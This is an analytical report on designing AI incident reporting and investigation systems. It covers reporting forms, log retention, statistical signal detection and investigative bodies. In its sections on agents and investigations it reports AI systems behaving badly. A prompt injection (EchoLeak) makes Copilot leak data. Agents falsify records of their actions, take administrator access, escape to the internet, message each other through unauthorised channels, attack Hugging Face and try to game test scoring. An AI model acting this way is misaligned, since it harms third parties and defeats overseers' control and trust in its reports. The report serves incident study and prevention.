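People filling in a form tend to pick the nearest category on offer. Suppose that in April 2025 a woman reported that her husband believed ChatGPT was revealing cosmic truths to him. If the form opened with a list of harms, she might tick "psychological" and move on. With an empty box first, she would probably mention the details that made the problem new, such as the months of conversation and the chatbot's constant agreement.

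Sidhu and colleagues put free text before categories throughout their template. Reporters describe the effects before choosing a type of harm, and describe the cause they suspect before ticking a category. In the account of the incident itself, the template asks them to describe what the system did without explaining why. This is good advice, because an early theory about the cause can influence how everyone reads the rest of the report.

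Most of the OECD's lists end with "other (specify)", which helps only if somebody reads the answers. For example, two years after the AI Incident Database launched, reports that did not meet its definition of an incident had piled up in the review queue (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*). An agency could have one person read the "other" answers every week and propose a new category when similar answers keep appearing.

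Reporters also need a way to say that they are unsure. In one early classification on the AI Incident Database, 41 incidents had caused harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were "unclear/unknown". Without that last option, whoever classified the incidents would have had to guess in nearly half the cases. Sidhu and colleagues let reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. The OECD's mandatory question about how the AI system is linked to the incident has no "unknown" option, so a reporter who doesn't know may have to choose "other".

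### Classifying harms and causes

A form should record harms and causes separately, because the same harm can have different causes. An overdose can result from a chatbot's wrong answer or from a patient misreading a correct one. For harms, CSET adopts the OECD's seven types: physical, psychological, reputational, economic, environmental, harm to the public interest and harm to human rights. CSET's 2023 harm framework leaves room for new categories and distinguishes harm that has occurred from harm that may occur.

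Causes are harder to classify. The OECD lists six ways in which an AI system can be linked to an incident, including direct cause, contributing factor and human error. One covers both overreliance and intentional misuse. A report about a doctor who accepted an AI tool's wrong diagnosis would therefore fall into the same category as one about a stalker who used facial recognition, and readers could distinguish them only by the written explanations.

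Broad categories can hide differences that matter for repairs. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, cite two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle. The system failed to cope with unexpected braking in one and misidentified a stop sign in the other. A classification could easily assign both accidents the same harm category and technical cause, although engineers would have to fix different things.

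Very specific categories go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on the AI methods used before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". The AI Incident Database offers several classifications, but nobody has applied any of them to all its entries. It seems best to give reporters a few broad categories and have trained staff add finer ones later. Staff can then reclassify old reports when the categories change, if the agency has kept the original text.

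### What an investigator needs from an AI agent

An agent's harmful action may come at the end of hundreds of steps, so a description of the outcome explains little. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Outsiders cannot tell from the public information whether Copilot failed to distinguish those instructions from the user's, or distinguished them and complied anyway.

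Ezell and colleagues sort causes into three groups. System factors come from choices developers made in building the agent, such as its training data or standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the task and surroundings, such as a broken tool or a malicious web page. "Cognitive errors" are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The term describes behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind.

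These groups apply to the 20 visa applications that Anthropic's model filed. The practice form's failure to load and the model's access to the live internet were contextual factors. The model made an error of understanding if it took the real form for a practice one, or an error of decision if it recognised the real form and submitted it anyway. An investigator would need the pages the model saw and its written reasoning to have a chance of telling which error it made.

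The table shows the main records. It follows Ezell and colleagues, except that the last row draws on Sidhu and colleagues and CSET.

| Record | What it can show | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, standing instructions and outside text that the agent read | What people asked for, and whether a hidden instruction redirected the agent | Redacted extracts in the report; full text in storage |
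| Written reasoning | Mistaken assumptions, or a plan to break a rule | The same |
| Actions, tool calls and their results | What the agent did, in order, and which errors it met | The same |
| Exact version and settings | Whether several incidents involve the same version | In the report |
| Tools, accounts and permissions | What the agent could reach, and who gave it access | Short list in the report; details in storage |
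| Log of recent changes | Whether an update introduced the fault | In storage |
| Safeguards, alerts and staff decisions | Whether people could have stopped the agent | Summary in the report; records in storage |

For the Hugging Face break-in, the last row would include the 27 June alert and the on-call staff's reasons for letting the test continue.

Some of these records are more reliable than others. Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its actions. Some of OpenAI's agents also falsified records of what they had done. Sidhu and colleagues recommend storing logs so that any unauthorised change is detectable. Companies should also make sure that an agent has no credentials for the system that stores its logs.

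Investigators who want to reproduce an incident need the same model version, surrounding software and settings, such as the "temperature", which controls how much the answers vary. They may also need access to the model itself, perhaps on the company's premises. A company that replaces the model after an incident should therefore keep a working copy of the old one.

### How long to keep the records

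Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage rules. Some incidents take people much longer than 30 days to notice. A 30-day limit would have erased the log of the false tip to the Philadelphia police more than a month before Anthropic detected the tip. Anthropic reported the first visa application only after about five months. It evidently still had enough evidence to find the Philadelphia tip, and its default for customers need not apply to internal tests.

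Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep logs for a default period and extend it when somebody needs to investigate. They also suggest keeping logs longer for agents that do riskier work, such as making purchases or helping with financial decisions. They don't propose a number of months. Six months would have covered both of Anthropic's cases, so it seems a reasonable minimum for agents that can act on outside websites.

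Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice keep incident reports for five years and records of their safety and risk management for at least ten, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Neither rule protects logs that a company deletes before it knows about an incident. For this reason, the Commission expects providers to track relevant information before anything goes wrong, according to act legal. When a report arrives, the company should immediately stop automatic deletion of the conversation concerned and any others that may involve the same fault.

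### The conflict with privacy

Sidhu and colleagues want logs to be complete enough to trace an incident, but they also want companies to collect as little sensitive data as possible, and they acknowledge that these aims conflict. Six months of logs from a personal agent could include its user's medical questions, passwords and family emails. Removing names only partly solves the problem, because a conversation about a rare disease in a small town may still identify the patient.

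Companies can reduce the privacy risk by keeping ordinary chats only briefly and keeping logs for longer only when an agent has powerful tools. They can put redacted extracts in the report, let a few investigators see the rest, and record who looks at what. They can also ask people who report a harm for permission to use their conversation. But that permission doesn't cover everyone whose words are in the logs, since an agent that reads a user's inbox also reads what other people wrote.

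Some customers have agreements under which the provider stores nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that this may make a full investigation impossible, and suggest limiting who qualifies for such agreements. But a hospital has good reason to want one, and a wrong answer from an AI system could be especially dangerous there. The hospital could keep the logs itself, under the confidentiality rules that already cover its patients' records.

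### One wrong answer in two reports

An invented case shows how a short report and a full one can fit together. Methotrexate is a drug that arthritis patients take once a week. On 3 March a patient asks a pharmacy's chatbot in Spanish how often to take it, and the chatbot answers "every day". The patient follows the advice and goes into hospital on 9 March.

Three days later, the patient fills in a two-minute public form, including a phone number and a conversation code copied from the chat window. The agency gives the report an incident number, then sends the incident number, conversation code and description to the provider without the patient's name. The provider uses the code to find the conversation, stops it from being deleted and files its own report under the same incident number.

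| | Patient's form, 12 March | Provider's first notice, 16 March | Provider's final report, 10 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | "The chat told me to take my weekly pill every day. I was using the Spanish version." | Chatbot gave a daily dose for a weekly drug | Full exchange, without personal details |
| When | "Last week" (estimated) | 3 March, 14:12 (known) | Fault began on 24 February and ended on 17 March |
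| AI system | The pharmacy's website chat | Model name, version and settings | The same, with a log of changes |
| Harm | "I'm in hospital" | One person in hospital; others unknown | One person in hospital; 37 others received the same answer |
| Cause | Left blank | Unknown; model error suspected | Translation mistake in a Spanish leaflet that the chatbot consulted |

The patient could not have supplied the version or the cause, and the provider's log ended with the answer, so it had no record of the hospital. The patient's free text also saved time. The provider's staff first tested the question in English and got the right answer, but then somebody noticed the patient's remark about the Spanish version.

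With a 30-day retention limit, the provider would have deleted the conversation on 2 April. If the patient had waited until after Easter to report it, the provider might have had nothing to examine.

Parts of this arrangement already exist. Ezell and colleagues note that people who send feedback to OpenAI can include a conversation's ID, so the company can find the right logs. Signatories of the EU's Code have to give users and other outsiders clear ways to report incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Without a conversation ID, the provider could search by pharmacy, date and drug, but its staff would have to read other patients' conversations to find the right one.

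The incident number works only if every agency involved uses it. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody in the EU has a duty to combine reports on high-risk systems with those on general-purpose models. If one incident led to a report of each kind, the authorities might never connect the two. They could agree on a common incident number now, before settling the rest of the form.

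## Finding new harms in the reports and estimating what is missing

An agency that receives thousands of reports has to find the few that point to a new harm and account for harm that nobody reported. Drug regulators have worked on both problems for decades, and their methods also apply to AI. The methods' main weakness applies too, as it does to crash reports: an agency can't calculate a rate of harm from a count of reports without figures on use.

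### Sorting the reports

Staff begin by removing duplicates so that they don't count several reports of one accident as separate accidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for American cases from 2025 involving chatbots and self-harm and found 77 matching entries. Only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general.

Software can do much of the work of matching new reports to known incidents. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, used 3,805 reports on 815 incidents from the AI Incident Database. A small language model turned each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and the software used these to rank existing incidents by how close they were to each new report. The right incident was among the top three for 98% of the test reports, compared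 with 58% for a method that matches words. But every test report belonged to an incident already in the database, so the experiment doesn't show whether the software can recognise a report that matches no existing incident, which is the kind an agency most wants to find.

Linking duplicate reports is better than deleting them, because a patient and a provider report different facts about the same event. The number of events reported through both channels also helps in estimating how many were reported through neither.

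Staff then rank the reports by urgency, based on how bad the harm would be if the report were true, whether it is still going on, and how many other people it could affect. A report that a chatbot is giving out a dangerous dose today should come before one about a death last year involving a discontinued product. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, warn that broad or vague reporting duties can overwhelm a system with poor reports. They would initially limit mandatory reporting to narrowly defined, severe events and leave lesser harms to voluntary reporting. That would keep the queue short, but a new harm can look trivial at first, as the emails to Sam Altman about ChatGPT's revelations did, so staff should also read a random sample of the lowest-ranked reports.

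The next step is to group similar accounts. People describing a new harm rarely use the same words. One family might write that a chatbot had "woken up", and another that their son thought he was living in a simulation. Software that compares meanings can group such accounts, but a person has to read them and decide what they have in common.

That person should also write a definition precise enough for others to count the same thing. Mengesha and colleagues propose stating who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count and over what period. Their question about chatbots and self-harm, for example, covers only American users who seek support, with conversations counted per calendar year.

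### Testing for a signal

Suppose staff have defined a category for delusions and find 40 such reports about a chatbot, Product A. Whether 40 is a lot depends on how many reports A receives about everything else, and on how often people mention delusions when they report other products. Disproportionality analysis, which makes this comparison, is the most common way to look for suspected side effects in reports on drugs already on sale, according to *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024).

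| | Reports mentioning delusions | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |
| All other products | 60 | 17,940 | 18,000 |

Delusions appear in 40/2,000 = 2% of the reports on A and in 60/18,000 = 0.33% of the reports on other products. The proportional reporting ratio is 2% divided by 0.33%, or 6.0. To allow for chance, analysts calculate a 95% interval:

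exp[ln(6.0) ± 1.96 × √(1/40 − 1/2,000 + 1/60 − 1/18,000)]

The square root is about 0.20, so the interval runs from about 4.0 to 8.9. A ratio this far above 1 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed the ratio using British drug reports. They counted a result as a signal if there were at least three cases, the ratio was at least 2 and chi-squared was at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from what chance would produce, and is about 100 for Product A. They found 481 signals among 15 newly marketed drugs between 1996 and 1998. Of these, 70% were known side effects and 13% probably came from the patients' illnesses. The remaining 17%, about 80 signals, needed further evaluation, which is few enough for people to work through.

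An older draft guideline from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) describes regularly screening drug reports with the same ratio. A study in EMA's catalogue applied a looser rule that required only three reports and an interval entirely above 1. With 100 AI products and 50 kinds of harm, an agency would have 5,000 combinations to test. Even if no product were worse than any other, about 2.5% of the intervals would lie entirely above 1 by chance, so the looser rule could flag up to about 125 combinations. Also requiring a ratio of at least 2 would remove many of these false alarms.

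Staff should also test a new category on reports that arrive after they define it. If they created the category because of a cluster of reports on Product A, testing it on those same reports will almost certainly produce a high ratio.

The ratio can miss real harms too. If every chatbot caused delusions equally often, A's ratio would be about 1, so an agency also needs to watch whether the share of all reports that mention delusions is rising. A wave of unrelated complaints can also hide a signal. If a price rise brought 3,000 complaints about A's billing, 40 of A's 5,000 reports would mention delusions and the ratio would fall to 2.4.

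### What publicity does to the ratio

Suppose a newspaper then runs a story about Product A and delusions, and 80 more people report delusions involving A. The true rate of harm has not changed, but the ratio rises to (120/2,080)/(60/18,000), or about 17. The new interval, from about 13 to 24, excludes the old value of 6.0 because the calculation accounts for chance but not for publicity.

The 80 reports may all be genuine, in which case the agency knows about more of the harm than before, but the ratio exaggerates the difference between A and products that were not in the news. Staff can check for this by asking when each event happened and what prompted the report. If most of the 80 describe events from before the story, the story probably uncovered old cases. Recalculating the ratio with only the reports filed before publication gives 6.0 again.

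An incident database can itself publicize a type of harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a blog post by the AI Incident Database that called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later the Guardian ran a story headlined "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds", although the "study" was an informal post. Such a headline could easily prompt more reports of deepfake fraud and raise the next count.

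### Why a signal is neither a rate nor proof of cause

A ratio of 6.0 does not mean that Product A's users are six times as likely to develop delusions. Suppose A has 400 million users and all the other products together have 200 million. That works out to one report of delusions for every 10 million users of A and three for every 10 million users of the others. A has a third as many such reports per user, and its ratio is high only because its users report so little else.

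The ratio also doesn't show that A caused the delusions. People who are already losing touch with reality may prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, or A may be popular with a group at higher risk. Fusaroli and colleagues point out that the absence of a signal doesn't show that a product is safe either. They cite research that found over-interpretation in more than 66% of published drug analyses, such as claiming a cause without dealing with possible biases or calculating a risk from reports alone.

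Fusaroli and colleagues want analysts to read the individual cases and then look for evidence outside the reports, such as clinical trials and studies that compare people who took a drug with people who did not. For Product A, the provider could measure how often signs of delusion appear in conversations before and after an update. Researchers could also follow new users alongside similar people who don't use the product. If neither study found a difference, the agency could reasonably give the signal a lower priority.

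### Labelling errors

All of this assumes that the reports are categorized correctly, and researchers increasingly use language models to categorize them. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to label the responses to 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC repository. In a check of 200 of them, the model's labels matched human labels 87% of the time for what action followed and 79% of the time for who was responsible for that action.

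People also disagree about labels. For *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a model classified 6,893 records, and two people labelled 300 of them without seeing the model's answers. The model agreed with each person more than the two people agreed with each other.

Mengesha and colleagues tested how well Claude 3.5 Haiku judged whether incidents matched their definitions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. For chatbot incidents, the average kappa was 0.81 between the model and people and 0.68 among the people. The model did worse at judging whether self-driving car incidents involved the right kind of harm, where its kappa with people was 0.51, compared with 0.80 among people. Only three or four people rated each topic, so these figures are a rough check.

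*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026) used votes from three models to label 6,639 incidents and treated those on which the models disagreed as ambiguous. Disagreement is a sensible way to choose which reports staff should read, although all three models can make the same mistake. The labels were less reliable for harms described in the style of news stories, as they are in most public databases.

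Even a very accurate model can spoil the analysis of a rare harm. A model that catches 90% of the reports about delusions and wrongly adds 1% of the others is right about 99% of the time. In the Product A example, it would flag about 56 of A's reports and 233 of the rest, most of them by mistake, and the ratio would fall from 6.0 to 2.1. If staff read the 289 flagged reports and threw out the mistakes, the ratio would return to 6.0, though they would still lack the ten reports the model missed. The best models of late 2026 are far stronger than the older ones in these studies and probably make fewer errors, but an agency should still measure the error rate separately for each rare category.

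### Harms that fall on one group

A harm may fall mainly on one group of users. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) test whether a group makes up a larger share of the reports than of the users. They applied the test to American reports of myocarditis (heart inflammation) after COVID-19 vaccination, in the order they arrived. One version of the test, which compared 29 groups by age and sex, flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 reports, on 22 February 2021. A more cautious version flagged the same group after 69 reports, on 28 March.

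The test suits an agency that checks its reports every week. Recalculating an ordinary ratio that often will eventually produce a false alarm, whereas the cautious version kept the chance of any false alarm over the whole period to at most 10%. However, the researchers already knew which side effect to look for, so the dates suggest how fast the test could have confirmed a suspicion. Finding the side effect without a prior suspicion would have taken longer.

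The method also needs an assumption about who reports. Suppose speakers of a dialect are 10% of a chatbot's users but file 30% of the reports about wrongly refused questions, three times as many as expected. If they are at most twice as likely as the average user to report a wrongful refusal when they get one, their true risk is at least 3/2 = 1.5 times the average. If they might be three times as likely to report, the data don't establish any extra risk. Often only the company would know that they are 10% of users.

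### Estimating the events nobody reported

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting the marked fish in a second catch. An agency can use the same method, called capture-recapture, with two reporting channels.

Suppose a public form records 200 events in a year, hospitals record 150, and 30 appear in both. The form recorded 30 of the hospitals' 150 events, or 20%. If it also recorded 20% of all events, its 200 reports imply a total of 1,000. The usual formula, 200 × 150/30, gives the same total. The two channels together recorded 200 + 150 − 30 = 320 different events, which would leave 680 that neither recorded. Chance alone makes the total uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 700 to 1,300.

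The calculation assumes that the channels are independent, meaning that an event in one is no more or less likely than other events to be in the other. This is often false. A death is more likely than a minor injury to reach both channels, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If there were 1,000 events and the overlap was 60, the formula would give 500. The estimate is too high when one channel replaces the other, for example because patients who have filled in the public form see no need to tell the hospital. With an overlap of 15, the formula would give 2,000.

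For AI harms, the estimate is probably more often too low than too high, because severe and well-publicised events tend to reach every channel. It is therefore safer to treat the estimate as a minimum. Comparing the AI Incident Database with the OECD's monitor would be especially misleading because both rely on much the same news.

Matching errors also affect the estimate. If staff failed to match ten of the 30 events reported through both channels, the estimate would rise to 1,500, which is another reason for agencies to use a common incident number. The method cannot count events that had no chance of being reported through either channel, such as the rejection of job applicants who never learn that software scored them.

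With three or more channels, statisticians can allow for some kinds of dependence between them. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) combines several reporting systems to estimate how many incidents they all missed and how many people died in those incidents. An AI agency would also need to estimate both incidents and people affected, because a missed incident could involve one person or thousands. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), an early attempt to apply the method to AI, uses incomplete logs of AI agents in place of reporting channels. All its data are synthetic, so we don't yet know how well the method works on real agents.

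### How much goes unreported in medicine

A more direct way to measure under-reporting is to search intensively for every case in a few places and check how many reached the reporting system. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared reports with more intensive data collection. In the median study, 94% of drug reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

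Serious reactions often went unreported too. In general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, but in the hospital studies of serious reactions it was still 95%.

Reporting rates in single studies vary just as much. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, reached the national programme. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 cases of severe skin reactions.

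An AI agency cannot simply apply these figures to its own reports. If it had 100 reports and assumed that 94% of events went unreported, it would estimate about 1,700 events. At 82% the estimate would be about 560, and at 98% it would be 5,000. The agency could instead copy the method by asking every patient at a few clinics whether they had acted on a chatbot's advice, then checking how many of the resulting harms were already in its files.

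*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies of why professionals don't report. Ignorance, such as the belief that only serious reactions need reporting, came up in 86% of the studies. Lethargy, which includes lack of time, came up in 85%, and fear of a lawsuit in 29%. The researchers saw little change since their 2009 review. Training raises reporting, but the effect wears off.

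Under-reporting is probably at least as bad for AI harms as for drug side effects, because most chatbot users, unlike doctors, have not been taught that harms occur and that a reporting system exists. The reports can still be useful, because a regulator needs only a few good ones to notice a new problem. Many drug safety signals still begin with one clinician who decides that an event might be important, according to *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists*.

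### Press reports compared with compulsory ones

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check an AI incident database against better data, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision and the miles driven. Abraham and colleagues compared monthly counts of 75 self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database, dated between July 2014 and February 2025, with the state's collision reports for the years both covered.

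The database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. Allowing for late press coverage raised it to 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases borrowed from public health, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". The phases based on the database matched those based on the state's data in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance (a kappa of 0.06).

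The researchers conclude that experts have to interpret the counts. They could identify Waymo's early tests, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023 by reading the database's reports on California. Their conclusion seems right, but they did the reading themselves and already had the state's figures. A fairer test would use experts who had not seen those figures.

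Their second case, deepfakes, has no official record to check against. They analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 and adjusted the counts for publicity using Google searches for "deepfake". The raw counts surged in 2023, but the adjusted counts had already risen in March 2022 and stayed high for the next 43 months. This pattern held when they varied their assumptions. The classification of the later period is less certain. Their full set of rules classed it as "endemic mitigated", but they changed this to "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure was working. Adjusting for searches could also remove part of a real increase, since people may search more because the harm is growing.

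### The missing denominator

Most AI products lack a public denominator, a measure of use that would turn a count of harms into a rate. In the deepfake study, Abraham and colleagues had to estimate it from the "stars" that users of GitHub, a code-sharing site, had given to eight deepfake tools. Stars measure interest among programmers, so they may not reflect use by criminals, even those who use a tool every day.

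As with crash reports, ranking companies by number of incidents means little without a denominator, such as how widely each company's systems are used. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with what companies told investors, links OpenAI to more incidents than any other company in its sample except Alphabet. That may only reflect how many people use ChatGPT and how closely the press follows it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) warns that its counts do not measure how common failures are or how risky a vendor is. Companies with good disclosure programmes are more visible in the registry, and people seldom report safeguards that worked.

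Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends in reports are safer to rely on than totals. If 6% of harms reach a database every year, the total is far too low, but when reports double, harm has doubled too. But if publicity raises the reported share from 6% to 12%, reports double even if the amount of harm hasn't changed.

Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate the trend in use and the trend in harm separately. They call a harm "escalating" if harm per use is rising while use is steady or growing, and "mitigating" if use is growing but harm per use is not. For self-driving cars, reported incidents nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, but estimated miles driven more than tripled, so they classify this harm as mitigating. They don't classify a harm when the data are too weak, as with cyberattacks on large financial firms, where nobody knows how many attacks fail.

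Their main case concerns chatbots and self-harm. They applied OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users express suicidal planning or intent to all American chatbot users, which gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. From OpenAI's published tests, they inferred that ChatGPT gave an undesired answer in about 60% of these conversations until July 2025 and in about 8% by the end of the year. They estimated that conversations with undesired answers rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while their share fell from 60% to about a third. Most of these conversations probably led to no injury. They classify the harm as mitigating, but give this classification a probability of only 59%.

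The conclusion that chatbots became safer per conversation is more fragile than the large numbers make it seem, because it rests on OpenAI's tests of its own product. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by OpenAI's failure rate, so dividing harm by conversations only gave them back an average of OpenAI's test results. Those tests used deliberately challenging conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones, and other companies' chatbots may have improved less.

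Companies may not want competitors to see their usage figures, which would provide better denominators, but an agency could receive the figures in confidence and publish only the rates.

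## Investigating reports and acting on them

A signal gives an agency a reason to look more closely, but somebody still has to find out what happened, stop the harm and prevent a repeat. The invented case of the pharmacy chatbot that told patients to take methotrexate daily instead of weekly shows what this work involves.

The pharmacy should first switch off the Spanish version, even before anyone knows why it gave the wrong dose. It then has to tell the 37 other people who received the same answer, because some may still be taking the drug every day. Meanwhile, the provider saves the conversations, the leaflet and a copy of the unrepaired system, because a hurried repair can destroy evidence.

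The first cause investigators find is seldom the only one. Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong answer about methotrexate because it relied on a mistranslated leaflet. The translation mistake doesn't explain why nobody checked the leaflet before the chatbot started using it. In a root-cause investigation, investigators continue until they find a cause whose correction would also prevent similar failures. Having a pharmacist check every translated leaflet, rather than just correcting this one, would also protect patients on other drugs.

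Somebody then has to check that the correction works. Suppose the chatbot gave the wrong dose in 5% of Spanish conversations about the drug. If the repaired version answers 20 test questions without a mistake, that is weak evidence, because the faulty version would do the same 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The faulty version would pass a 60-question test only about 5% of the time. Finally, the provider or the agency publishes the lesson so that other pharmacies can check their own leaflets.

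If an investigation stops at the first cause, the problem can recur. On 5 July 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's responders found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service that supplied software to test environments. According to OpenAI, they took the service offline, preserved its storage, fixed the flaw and told the software's maker about it. But OpenAI had not dealt with the reasons agents kept attacking the service. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way through the rebuilt service to the internet. Responders had noticed in June that agents were using the service to exchange messages, but the leaders of incident response either did not know about this or did not grasp its significance.

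### Telling the people affected

Notifying a victim can help the investigation as well as the victim. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside platform, and contacted the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in it had disclosed four days earlier. Its own investigation had also found the address of an OpenAI server, but neither company could easily have made the connection alone.

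The Frontier Model Forum's industry guidance, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), calls for "timely notification of actionable information to the right sets of actors". Which information is actionable depends on the recipient. The owner of a stolen password needs to know which password to change, and a patient taking a drug daily on a pharmacy chatbot's mistaken advice needs to know to stop the daily doses and call a doctor. If the chatbot doesn't ask for names, the pharmacy may have to put a warning on its website and check who has recently collected the drug.

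### Who investigates

The company can start investigating within minutes. It has the logs and the model, and it can require its staff to answer questions. But it is judging its own conduct, and an engineer who blames a manager's deadline may hesitate to tell an investigator who works for the same manager. The company's lawyers may also control which findings are released. OpenAI's outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were assisting its lawyers, an arrangement that can keep experts' work out of court.

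A regulator can demand documents and fine a company that refuses. But when a candid answer can lead to a penalty, lawyers will draft the replies and employees will volunteer little. An independent safety board can compel evidence but cannot punish anyone, so people have one less reason to withhold information.

| Investigator | What it can compel | Who may keep quiet | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
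| The company | Its own staff, logs and models | Employees who would have to blame a manager | Its own products, immediately |
| A regulator with powers to punish | Documents and answers | The company and anyone who could be liable | Other companies' products, by order |
| An independent safety board | Evidence and testimony | People who fear lawsuits over the facts | Nothing directly; it recommends |
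| Evaluators invited by the company | Nothing | Employees, and evaluators who want another invitation | Nothing directly |

### How the US safety board separates cause from blame

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the usual model for an independent board. In July 1989, United Airlines Flight 232 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, killing 112 of the 296 people on board. *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (1991), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, summarises the Board's duties as establishing the facts and probable cause of an accident and recommending ways to prevent similar ones. The Board can subpoena records and witnesses, but it cannot fine an airline or award damages. Companies involved in an accident may lend it technical experts, but not lawyers.

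Federal law bars the Board's reports from lawsuits for damages. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 835.2 Definitions* (2011) defines these as the reports containing the Board's determinations, including the probable cause. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which the court excluded such a report even though one side argued that it was relying only on the facts in it. Litigants can still use the facts the Board uncovers, which it also sets out in separate factual reports.

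This separation makes it easier to be frank. A mechanic who admits to skipping a check may help prevent the next crash, but if the Board's conclusion could decide a lawsuit worth millions, the airline's lawyers would fight over its wording. The Board and a court also ask different questions. The Board might trace a crash to a confusing cockpit display and recommend a new one even if nobody was negligent, whereas a court has to decide whether somebody broke a legal duty and owes compensation.

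The protection is partial, since the mechanic's admission is a fact and may still reach a court. Hiding the facts as well would be unfair to victims. AOPA's *The impact of NTSB reports in civil litigation* notes that the factual report is often the only evidence pilots and their families have of the aircraft's condition after an accident. Lawsuits have also uncovered facts that the Board missed, and the Board can revise its finding on the cause.

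An AI safety board could divide its work in the same way. Courts could use its record of what an agent did and when, but not its opinion on why. The two would sometimes be hard to separate. For example, a statement that an agent "tried to deceive" its developer mixes what the agent did with an interpretation of it. The board would also share the NTSB's main weakness, which is that others can ignore its recommendations, as NHTSA did when the NTSB asked for mileage figures from carmakers.

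### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

No safety board investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse its agents' behaviour. Both groups published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own report.

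According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the groups agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had added. Three researchers planned to spend two days at the company but spent six because OpenAI invited them back twice. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

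The extra visits led the researchers to substantially revise their report. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received 1,196, selected by whether the agent had used the main message board. Investigators who cannot choose their own data have to rely on someone else's judgment of what is relevant.

METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts this with an earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible.

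METR and OpenAI also explain the attack differently. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to the test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The explanation affects the fix, because hiding the solutions better would do little to stop agents that were trying to fool the scoring.

The agreement did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs, so METR drew no lessons about how the company was organised. OpenAI itself found that new kinds of agent behaviour did not always fit its categories of safety or security incident, and that responding could require several specialist teams. It is now specifying which teams must respond, who may stop a test and who coordinates notices to affected parties.

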